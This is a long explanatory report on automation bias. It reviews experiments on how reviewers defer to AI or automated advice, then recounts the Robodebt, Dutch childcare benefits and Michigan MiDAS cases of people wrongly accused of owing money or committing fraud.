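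The Pakistani trial had no group of doctors working without advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations left doctors worse off than having none. In a separate trial of diagnostic reasoning, reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), physicians scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. Those scores are not comparable with the 73.3% from Pakistan because the cases and marking differed. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes findings from trials without the necessary comparison group as a "signal", one grade below a demonstrated effect.

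The objection raises a good point about the cause, but it matters less for the harm. A claimant loses her payments whether the caseworker defers to computers in particular or to any confident adviser. The cause does matter when an office chooses a remedy. If people are simply easy to mislead, warning them about computers misses much of the problem, and replacing the fraud software with tips from neighbours would not make the caseworker more careful. None of the trials described here followed up *Trust or Verify?* by testing a human adviser, although *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested a nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians.

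In their comparison of West Point cadets with young members of the public, Kahn and colleagues attributed advice on an aircraft's identity to an AI algorithm in some rounds and to a human analyst in others. Members of the public changed their answer in 12.1% of rounds with the AI and 11.1% with the analyst. Cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. The difference between AI and analyst was not statistically significant in either group, which fits the view of Zwaan and colleagues that the source of advice matters little.

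This is only weak support, though, because those percentages count every change of mind, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The public sample also included only university-educated respondents aged 25 or under, a small part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the full survey, the differences between the kinds of advice were statistically significant. The cadets switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference.

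The public's rate of automation bias was more than double the cadets' (9.0% against 3.9%, or about 18% against 8% where the advice was wrong), but some of the public's switching to follow the advice may have been sensible, because people who are guessing lose little by doing so. Participants had only two options, and in the practice rounds the public chose correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found the cadets less prone to follow wrong advice, so skill at the task does not appear to explain the whole gap.

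### When the advice is discriminatory

Many labels can't be checked against a known answer the way "friendly" or "hostile" can for an aircraft. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a harder case of this kind, whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

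The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In 2023 the researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third the generic model's. The professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Those with the generic model also read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

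Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which discriminated, as the fair one. Without a model, they had favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither sex, and with the generic model they favoured men and were less likely to choose Italians. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

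Yet Gaudeul and colleagues call the general pattern algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model. People can therefore ignore advice most of the time, and it can still shift overall lending decisions against a group such as women.

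Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own, which would be selective adherence. Their results give this conclusion limited support, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same degree with either model as with none. Someone who prefers men will often agree with a model that prefers men, but would have made many of the same choices without it.

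Whether the generic model's advice was wrong depends on the standard. In cross-validation it predicted repayment correctly 91.7% of the time, against 84.5% for the fair model, so a lender who cared only about repayment had a reason to prefer it. But it was unfair because it used gender and nationality to assess people. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this problem for the overseers required by the EU's AI Act, who have to protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. If the provider and the office using the system define fairness differently, it isn't clear which definition the overseer should apply.

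HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people choosing job candidates followed the bias in a simulated AI's suggestions. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without any suggestions and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The researchers gave the qualified candidates equal credentials, so that a consistent preference for one race could not reflect merit.

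### From volunteers to officials

None of these experiments tested benefits officers reviewing fraud flags or detectives reviewing face matches. The Joint Research Centre's experiments came closest because their participants did similar work for a living, but they were choosing between strangers for a few euros. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Volunteers in a vignette study have no employer to please. They also have no backlog and know that someone is checking their answers, so they are probably more careful than a caseworker on the fortieth file of the day.

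Other differences, though, suggest that experiments overstate the problem. Experimenters plant many errors and choose ones they expect to be tempting. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their screening mammograms read either with support from a real AI system or by the standard two readers. The AI-supported readings found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard readings, and took 44% less reading work. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a measure called specificity. A radiologist who is fooled by four in five planted errors may therefore still do better with AI in a clinic where such errors are rare.

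In fraud screening, most of the flags can be false, a far larger share than in any of these experiments. Reviewers might learn to distrust such a system if they found out which flags were wrong, but an office that records every confirmed flag as fraud never tells them. Even feedback may not be enough. In an opinion article for The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

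There is less evidence from real decisions, and it is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The Parliament Magazine article cites child-welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, but also failures of oversight in policing and sentencing. Professionals can evidently catch a system's mistakes in some jobs, and how often they accept wrong answers in one job is a poor guide to how often they do in another.

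This uncertainty makes a large difference to how many people would keep a false label. In the earlier example of a national benefits agency, the system flagged 49,500 honest claimants. If caseworkers confirmed false flags as often as young members of the public followed wrong advice about aircraft, about 18% of the time, about 8,900 of those claimants would keep the label. At the 65% rate from the flight experiment, about 32,200 would. An agency could measure its own rate by falsely flagging the files of claimants it knows to be honest, adding them to the queue, and counting how many its caseworkers confirm. It would have to remove those files before anyone stopped a payment.

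## Why do reviewers let wrong labels stand?

The main psychological explanation for automation bias is that other tasks draw attention away from checking. This helps explain why neither expertise nor practice solved the problem in the studies covered by Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Experts face the same queue of cases as novices, and with practice reviewers mostly see more flags that seem fine. The review also found automation bias in teams, so a second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed.

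Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how users could get into the habit of checking a system less. Each correct output raises the user's trust, so the user checks a little less. Because the system is usually right, this usually has no bad result, which encourages the user to check even less. A visible failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

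### Three routes to the same mistake

Manzey and colleagues had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. Students could test its diagnosis by clicking on gauges, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The clicks let the researchers see which readings each student had opened. The students also had other tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

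In the first experiment, 18 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and seven of them had skipped at least one necessary check. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had slowed down sharply when a reading did not fit, but these eleven spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones.

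A second experiment, with 88 students, looked for the reason. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not checked all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all of them but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower.
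- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions reliably. The memory test is also imperfect, because noticing a conflict probably makes a reading easier to remember. But the timings from the first experiment support the same conclusion, and only one of the eleven students knowingly chose the aid's output over the evidence.

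Audits of human oversight can miss the second route, in which reviewers look at the evidence without taking it in. A benefits office, for example, might check only whether its caseworkers had opened the payslip. Eleven of the 18 students in the first experiment would have passed an equivalent check. Moving the payslip to the top of the screen might not help these reviewers, but they might do better if they had to write down what it says before they decide.

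Seeing the aid fail once made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Students who had seen the early failure gradually regained trust in the aid over about twenty correct diagnoses, but they kept opening nearly all the readings needed to check its diagnoses.

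Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, which does not fit the account of a slowly growing habit. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short to show an effect that takes months to develop in a real job.

### When disagreeing is more work

Students in the first experiment checked almost everything when the fault was simple. They checked less when confirming a diagnosis meant intervening in the system and watching what happened, especially with the most automated version of the aid. Effort therefore seems to matter as well as attention. A much larger experiment tested the effect of effort directly.

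In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Half the participants could reject a figure with one click, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

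Participants who had to do the extra work of supplying the right figure accepted more of the wrong suggestions and rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. An employer who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the increase in wrongly accepted suggestions. This matters in a benefits office, where wrongly accepting a flag harms an honest claimant, while wrongly rejecting one lets a fraudster keep the money.

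Results also varied with attitudes towards AI and automation, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, so some other difference between the two groups could explain part of this. Even so, an office that chose reviewers who were enthusiastic about the software would risk missing more errors.

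A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which seems to conflict with the finding that an early failure helped in the space capsule. Feedback may explain the difference. In the capsule, a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so students found out that the aid was wrong. People checking emissions tables got no such signal, and a caseworker who confirms a false flag usually doesn't get one either.

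Participants missed some errors for reasons that had little to do with deference. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors they could detect only by understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so they could not tell how many of these errors people would have missed anyway. A caseworker who does not know that employers often report departures late may read a payslip carefully and still wrongly see undeclared income. A warning about automation bias would not help that caseworker, who needs training in payroll.

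### Flags that match a suspicion

Reviewers defer to some flags more than others. In two experiments on selective adherence, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias in the sense of extra deference to a machine.

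The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in a later version with Dutch civil servants, run soon after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

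Where selective adherence does occur, it can make an even-handed system's results unfair. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people from the majority and 1,000 from a minority. If reviewers clear 60% of the false flags on the first group and 40% of those on the second, 400 people from the majority and 600 from the minority keep the label. An audit of the software alone would find no difference between the groups.

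Professional intuition can also lead reviewers to accept a wrong label. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgement in this way may correct some of a faulty system's errors, but a fair system can also do less to correct any bias they have.

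Agreement between officer and system can be misleading, too. An officer who already suspects a district may take the computer's recommendation as independent support. If the model learned from records of where officers made arrests, much of that support comes from the force's own past suspicions. Hiding a person's name or nationality from the reviewer might reduce selective adherence based on stereotypes, but it would not help with an officer's suspicion of a district.

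### What the office rewards

A caseworker who disagrees with a computer may lose time and standing, while volunteers in an experiment risk little by doing so. In the earlier example of a national agency, about 85% of flags were false, or about 51 of the 60 files a caseworker receives each day. Suppose clearing a flag requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes, and confirming one takes a click. Clearing all 51 would take 17 hours, so a caseworker with a target of 60 files could not do the job properly, however alert they were.

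Penalties can have the same effect. If a caseworker clears someone who later turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows who made the mistake. If the caseworker confirms a flag on an honest claimant, the office records a success unless the claimant appeals and wins. Suppose the first mistake hurts the caseworker ten times as much as the second. Confirming is then safer for the caseworker whenever the chance of fraud is above one in eleven, or about 9%. In the example, about 15% of flagged claimants are fraudsters, so caseworkers protecting themselves would confirm every flag without opening a file, even if they knew that most of the claimants were innocent.

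Reviewers may let a wrong label stand because they have more incentive to confirm a flag than to clear it. This would look like automation bias in the office's statistics, but training would not change it. The office would have to change the incentives, for instance by requiring the same written reasons for confirming a flag as for clearing it.

Reviewers sometimes let a wrong label stand because they have nothing to check it against. If the screen shows only "high risk" and another agency holds the payroll records, the caseworker can only follow the flag or guess. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that people in this position may rely on a computer they do not trust. They found evidence of this among clinicians who used software to look for hard-to-detect cancers on mammograms.

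The first flag may affect how reviewers interpret later evidence. Once the office has marked a claimant as a suspected fraudster, an unanswered letter looks like evasion, though the claimant may have moved house. A second caseworker who sees the first one's confirmation may treat it as further evidence. If two caseworkers each wrongly confirm 18% of false flags, about 3% survive both reviews when the caseworkers judge independently, but 18% survive when the second always follows the first. Beck and colleagues similarly warn about studies that measure quality by reviewer agreement, because reviewers who have seen the same suggestion may make the same mistake. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer would help, provided the flag is hidden too.

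### The same technology under different orders

Organisations can have very different procedures for using similar machines. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to identify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without human input.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Training relied more on rote drills than on judgement, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode,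 and a human operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Operators formally had oversight in those cases, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying radar contacts. Several qualified sailors take part, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

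The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it rests on a few disasters, leaves out the occasions when operators decided correctly, and involves two services that faced different threats. The Navy's manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained.

Sceptical reviewers can't protect people when the rules assume the worst about unresolved cases. According to the manual, if time was short and the correct friendly signal did not arrive, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could therefore distrust the equipment entirely and still treat a harmless aircraft as hostile. Similarly, if an office confirms any flag its caseworkers have not resolved by Friday, teaching them to doubt the software won't help the claimants whose files they never reach.

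### Is "over-reliance" the right word?

Alberdi and colleagues argue that words such as "complacency" and "over-reliance" are judgemental about the person and encourage designers to prescribe training when the cause lies elsewhere. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a clinician to examine. The software helped some clinicians with some cases and hindered others, and it could do harm even when clinicians said they distrusted it.

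They argue that relying on a good tool can be rational even when it leads to mistakes. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks the mammograms of 54 of them and of half the healthy women. An unmarked mammogram then has about a 1 in 830 chance of showing cancer, compared with 1 in 167 for the whole group. A reader with limited time is right to search the marked images harder. That reader may miss an unmarked cancer they would have found without the software, but still find more cancers overall.

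People can also do worse by relying on a system too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants averaged 64% accuracy but would have scored 80% by always following the AI system's advice. They thought the AI was right in fewer than six tasks out of ten and believed they could do better.

A common measure of over-reliance ignores how often the AI is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) measures it as the percentage of an AI's incorrect predictions that a person accepts, so someone who always follows the AI scores 100%, whether it is wrong once in a thousand cases or every other time. The measure can also count mistakes that the AI didn't cause. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, even participants who saw no AI suggestions had an "over-reliance" rate, because some of them made the same mistakes unaided. The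 rate was higher among people who saw wrong suggestions, so the advice did cause some mistakes, but fewer than the measure implies.

Ambiguous cases also inflate the measured rate of over-reliance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers excluded 23 ambiguous images from a set of 50. A reviewer who agrees with the AI on an ambiguous image may have made a defensible judgement that differs from the official answer.

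These objections are weaker when a reviewer is deciding whether to confirm an accusation. Alberdi and colleagues deal with omission errors, but confirming a false flag is a commission error. Whether it was reasonable to trust the flag depends on what share of flags are right, and in the national agency example only about 15% are.

Caseworkers need to know how many of the system's recent flags turned out to be false. If the agency truthfully tells them only that the system classifies about 95% of all claimants correctly, and a caseworker trusts the flags because of that figure, whoever supplied it is at least as much at fault as the caseworker.

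Alberdi and colleagues warn that a remedy aimed at one cause can make another worse. A designer might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks, so that they search the whole image first. But the extra step takes time, and readers who are short of time search less thoroughly. The invented caseworker would face the same problem if her office made her write out her own view of all sixty files before showing her the flags, but kept her daily target the same.

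## What happened to people falsely accused of owing money or committing benefit fraud?

Between 2015 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government compared welfare records with tax records and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The system used a fixed formula, not machine learning. Its output went largely unreviewed, so automation bias, which requires a human reviewer, largely does not apply.

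### How averaging created a debt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, calculates a person's payment each fortnight, and the amount falls as that fortnight's earnings rise. The tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's actual pay for each fortnight.

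Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no earnings. The formula averages her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it counts her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefit. If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, someone earning A$1,000 is due only A$50. The formula therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850 although she owes nothing.

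The woman, her employer and the tax office all reported correct figures, so more accurate records would not have helped her. Only evidence of when she had earned the money could have, and the annual total did not contain it.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, and it can err in a claimant's favour. Under the same invented rules, someone on benefit all year who earned A$200 a fortnight in one half and nothing in the other should receive A$12,350, but averaging gives A$13,000. Errors in that direction did not lead to demands for repayment. Benefit claimants are also more likely than most people to have uneven earnings, since many of them claim because their work has stopped.

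### Who had to disprove the debt

Centrelink had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but its officers had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They looked at the file and could ask the claimant or the employer for payslips. Officers got through about 20,000 cases a year this way. Robodebt removed most of that work and, at its height, sent about 20,000 letters a week.

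The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income online. If someone did not reply, or could not produce payslips, Centrelink used the averaged figure. Some of the earnings were five or more years old, and some letters went to people's old addresses. The burden of proof shifted from the agency to the claimant, who often needed documents that the agency could have demanded from an employer far more easily.

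Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the first class action, had twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Kath Madgwick told SBS News that her son Jarred took his own life within hours of receiving a notice that he owed A$2,000.

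Officials had reason to doubt the method from the beginning, because government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside debts based on averaging alone, and the government did not challenge those decisions in court. People who appealed could get their debts cancelled, but the government kept using the formula to raise new debts against others. In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and it stopped relying on averaging alone.

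Training caseworkers to be more sceptical would have done little here, because caseworkers never saw most of the debts. Trust in the computer mattered most among the people who approved the scheme, some of whom had misleading information.

### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

The Australian government wrongly took about A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. The government announced refunds in 2020, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that news reports valued at A$1.8 billion. Only A$112 million of that was compensation. Most of it was refunds and cancelled debts, which put people roughly where they would have been without the scheme.

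A royal commission, an independent public inquiry with strong powers, then uncovered information that had not been considered in the 2021 settlement, and lawyers took it back to court. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

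The average payment is about A$3,800. That may be generous for someone who paid A$300 they didn't owe and was refunded within two years, but it is small for someone who lost a home. The distribution scheme allows both fixed and individually assessed payments, so the amounts people receive should partly reflect these differences in harm. The class representatives will receive A$20,000 to A$25,000 each.

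Without a change in the law, a claimant still on benefits could have lost part of the compensation, because the income test that Robodebt had misapplied might have counted it as income. On 17 September 2026 Parliament passed an act to prevent this, and it received royal assent the next day, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The act exempts the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits and from rules that let the government recover compensation. AAP News reported that the payments would also be tax-free and were due before the end of 2026.

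Findings against individuals took longer. In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate because it thought significant new evidence unlikely. It later changed course, and in March 2026 NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) gives the details:

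- Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal that became Robodebt for a cabinet committee.
- Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, during the Ombudsman's own investigation of the scheme.

The Ombudsman was the body best placed to stop Robodebt two years before the courts did, but it relied on the department to explain how the scheme worked and whether it was lawful.

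The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It found that he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. It made no recommendations and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges, which de Somerville called "grossly disappointing". A separate public service inquiry found in 2024 that Renée Leon, who from 2017 headed the department running the scheme, breached the rules for public servants 13 times, partly by misrepresenting legal advice.

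### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate, but a harsh repayment rule and human fraud teams also caused much of the harm.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves, and the tax authority's benefits service settles the account later. For years the service took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed. For example, if a year's childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,800, a parent who could prove paying only €1,100 of the remaining €1,200 had to repay the full €10,800.

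From 2013 the service also used a risk classification model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each application from 0 to 1 for the risk that it was wrong, and officials manually checked the highest-scoring ones. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Staff had also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud by hand, so removing it from the model would not have ended its use in investigations.

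The official who received a high-scoring application could not see why it had scored high. A foreign nationality or a change in childcare hours might have raised the score, but the official could only search the file for something that might explain the suspicion. Because the benefit required contracts, invoices and proof of every payment, a determined search could easily turn up a missing document.

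An official could correctly record that a receipt was missing, and the parent could still be falsely labelled a fraudster, because losing a receipt isn't fraud. Reviewers who check only whether the paperwork is complete can't clear an honest parent whose paperwork is incomplete. This differs from the experiments, in which participants accepted an answer that other evidence contradicted.

### How much harm came from the model?

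The all-or-nothing rule explains most of the size of the debts, and the model helped determine which parents got them, although nobody can divide the harm exactly between the model, the law and the fraud teams. Without the model, officials would have chosen files by tip-off or at random, and some other parent who was €100 short would still have owed €10,800. Officials using the model would still have checked foreign parents too often if the rule had not existed, but a parent who was €100 short would have faced a far smaller bill.

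The fraud teams often bypassed individual scores. When they suspected a childminding agency, they could stop the benefits of all the parents who used it. In the best-known investigation, in 2014, they did this to about 300 families. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

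One family's case, on which a court in The Hague ruled in November 2026, also suggests that the model was not the main cause. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the tax authority reclaimed large sums from the mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, a period that began well before the model was introduced. The authority took part of the money by withholding other benefits, including help with rent and healthcare. The debts grew with each clawback and left the family in serious financial need.

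Officials could also label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross fault" in receiving money they had to repay. According to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026), this label could prevent the parent from getting a personal repayment plan or an out-of-court debt settlement. A parent who had lost a receipt could owe a year's benefit and be refused extra time to repay it.

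### Sixteen thousand parents still waiting

The Dutch government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2026 it had nearly finished deciding who counted as a victim and processing their applications for debt help, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the text of a progress letter sent to parliament on 18 September. It has been much slower to compensate victims for their actual losses.

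The government aims to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, told parliament in September that the government would miss this target without new measures. The bottleneck is SGH, a foundation where parents tell their story and receive an assessment based on it. SGH completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675. Parents can instead list their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, and may get an offer within a month, but four in five choose SGH.

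About 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision on their actual losses, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on 2 December. If four fifths of them go through SGH, it would have 12,800 cases to complete. At 300 a month it would finish in 2030, and even at 675 a month the work would continue into the spring of 2028. This estimate is rough because parents may switch routes, but it suggests that doubling SGH's output would not be enough unless more parents chose the website.

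The parents' preference for the slow route is understandable, because on a claims form they have to itemise their losses for the state that once took away their benefits over missing paperwork. But the wait can be long. In parliamentary questions, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026) cited a newspaper report that parents at SGH waited 180 days before anyone took up their claim.

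Courts have been unable to speed up decisions on these claims. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, still gives the benefits service two weeks to decide an overdue claim because the law sets that period, though it admits this is unrealistic. A late agency normally has to pay a penalty for each day of delay, but the Council has set the penalty at zero for these claims until 3 June 2027, reasoning that it would not speed up decisions and could make matters worse. The Council acknowledged that this is in tension with parents' right to effective legal protection.

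The finance ministry may also have wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more. At €30,000 each, the payments would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays the finding about the parents, which the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 based on accounts from seven people closely involved in the assessments. NRC also saw internal emails and memos in which staff had warned of the problem, and reported that senior officials and politicians ignored the warnings.

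The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but replied that nobody could reach a sound conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. This is a fair objection to the figure's precision, since the figure rests on insiders' judgement. The reply is less reassuring about the redress, because the ministry has no plan to establish the correct number. It does not intend to reclaim the money, and a second round of clawbacks would be hard to defend after the harm caused by the first.

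The ministry has to decide how much proof to require, much as a fraud detection system needs a threshold for flagging people. Strong proof would exclude real victims who may have lost their papers because of the scandal, but accepting weak proof means paying people who suffered no injustice. A mistaken payment doesn't harm the person who receives it, which favours a low threshold, but according to NRC the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. Parents whom the ministry wrongly recognised as victims can still claim further compensation, so they may now be waiting alongside the real victims.

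On 25 November 2026 the Hague district court held the state liable for the harm that one family's children had suffered, in addition to its liability to their mother. The law on childcare benefit protects the parent who applies, so breaking it did not by itself give the children a claim. The court instead relied on an unwritten duty of care. The state could foresee that eight years of large clawbacks would leave the family in need, and it should have weighed the children's interests, as the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires.

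The judges called the case exceptional and stressed that the ruling does not make the state liable to every child in the scandal. They have not yet set an amount of compensation and have urged the two sides to settle. The government argued that it owed the children nothing beyond the payment they had already received under a general scheme. On 3 December three members of parliament put questions about the ruling to the state secretary (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

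Child protection authorities also placed some victims' children in care. *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (1848.nl, 2026), a government letter of 25 September, presents them as young people harmed by repeated state intervention, beginning with the wrongful clawbacks. Under a bill the government sent to parliament in October, municipalities would continue to support victims until at least 2030, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

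### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by automating the accusation of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system of fixed rules that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When they didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could record fraud without any official looking at the case.

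MiDAS also had a version of Robodebt's error. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly across the weeks, so a person who worked for one month, then lost the job and claimed benefits, could appear to have worked while claiming. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest, and the state collected it by seizing tax refunds and taking money from wages.

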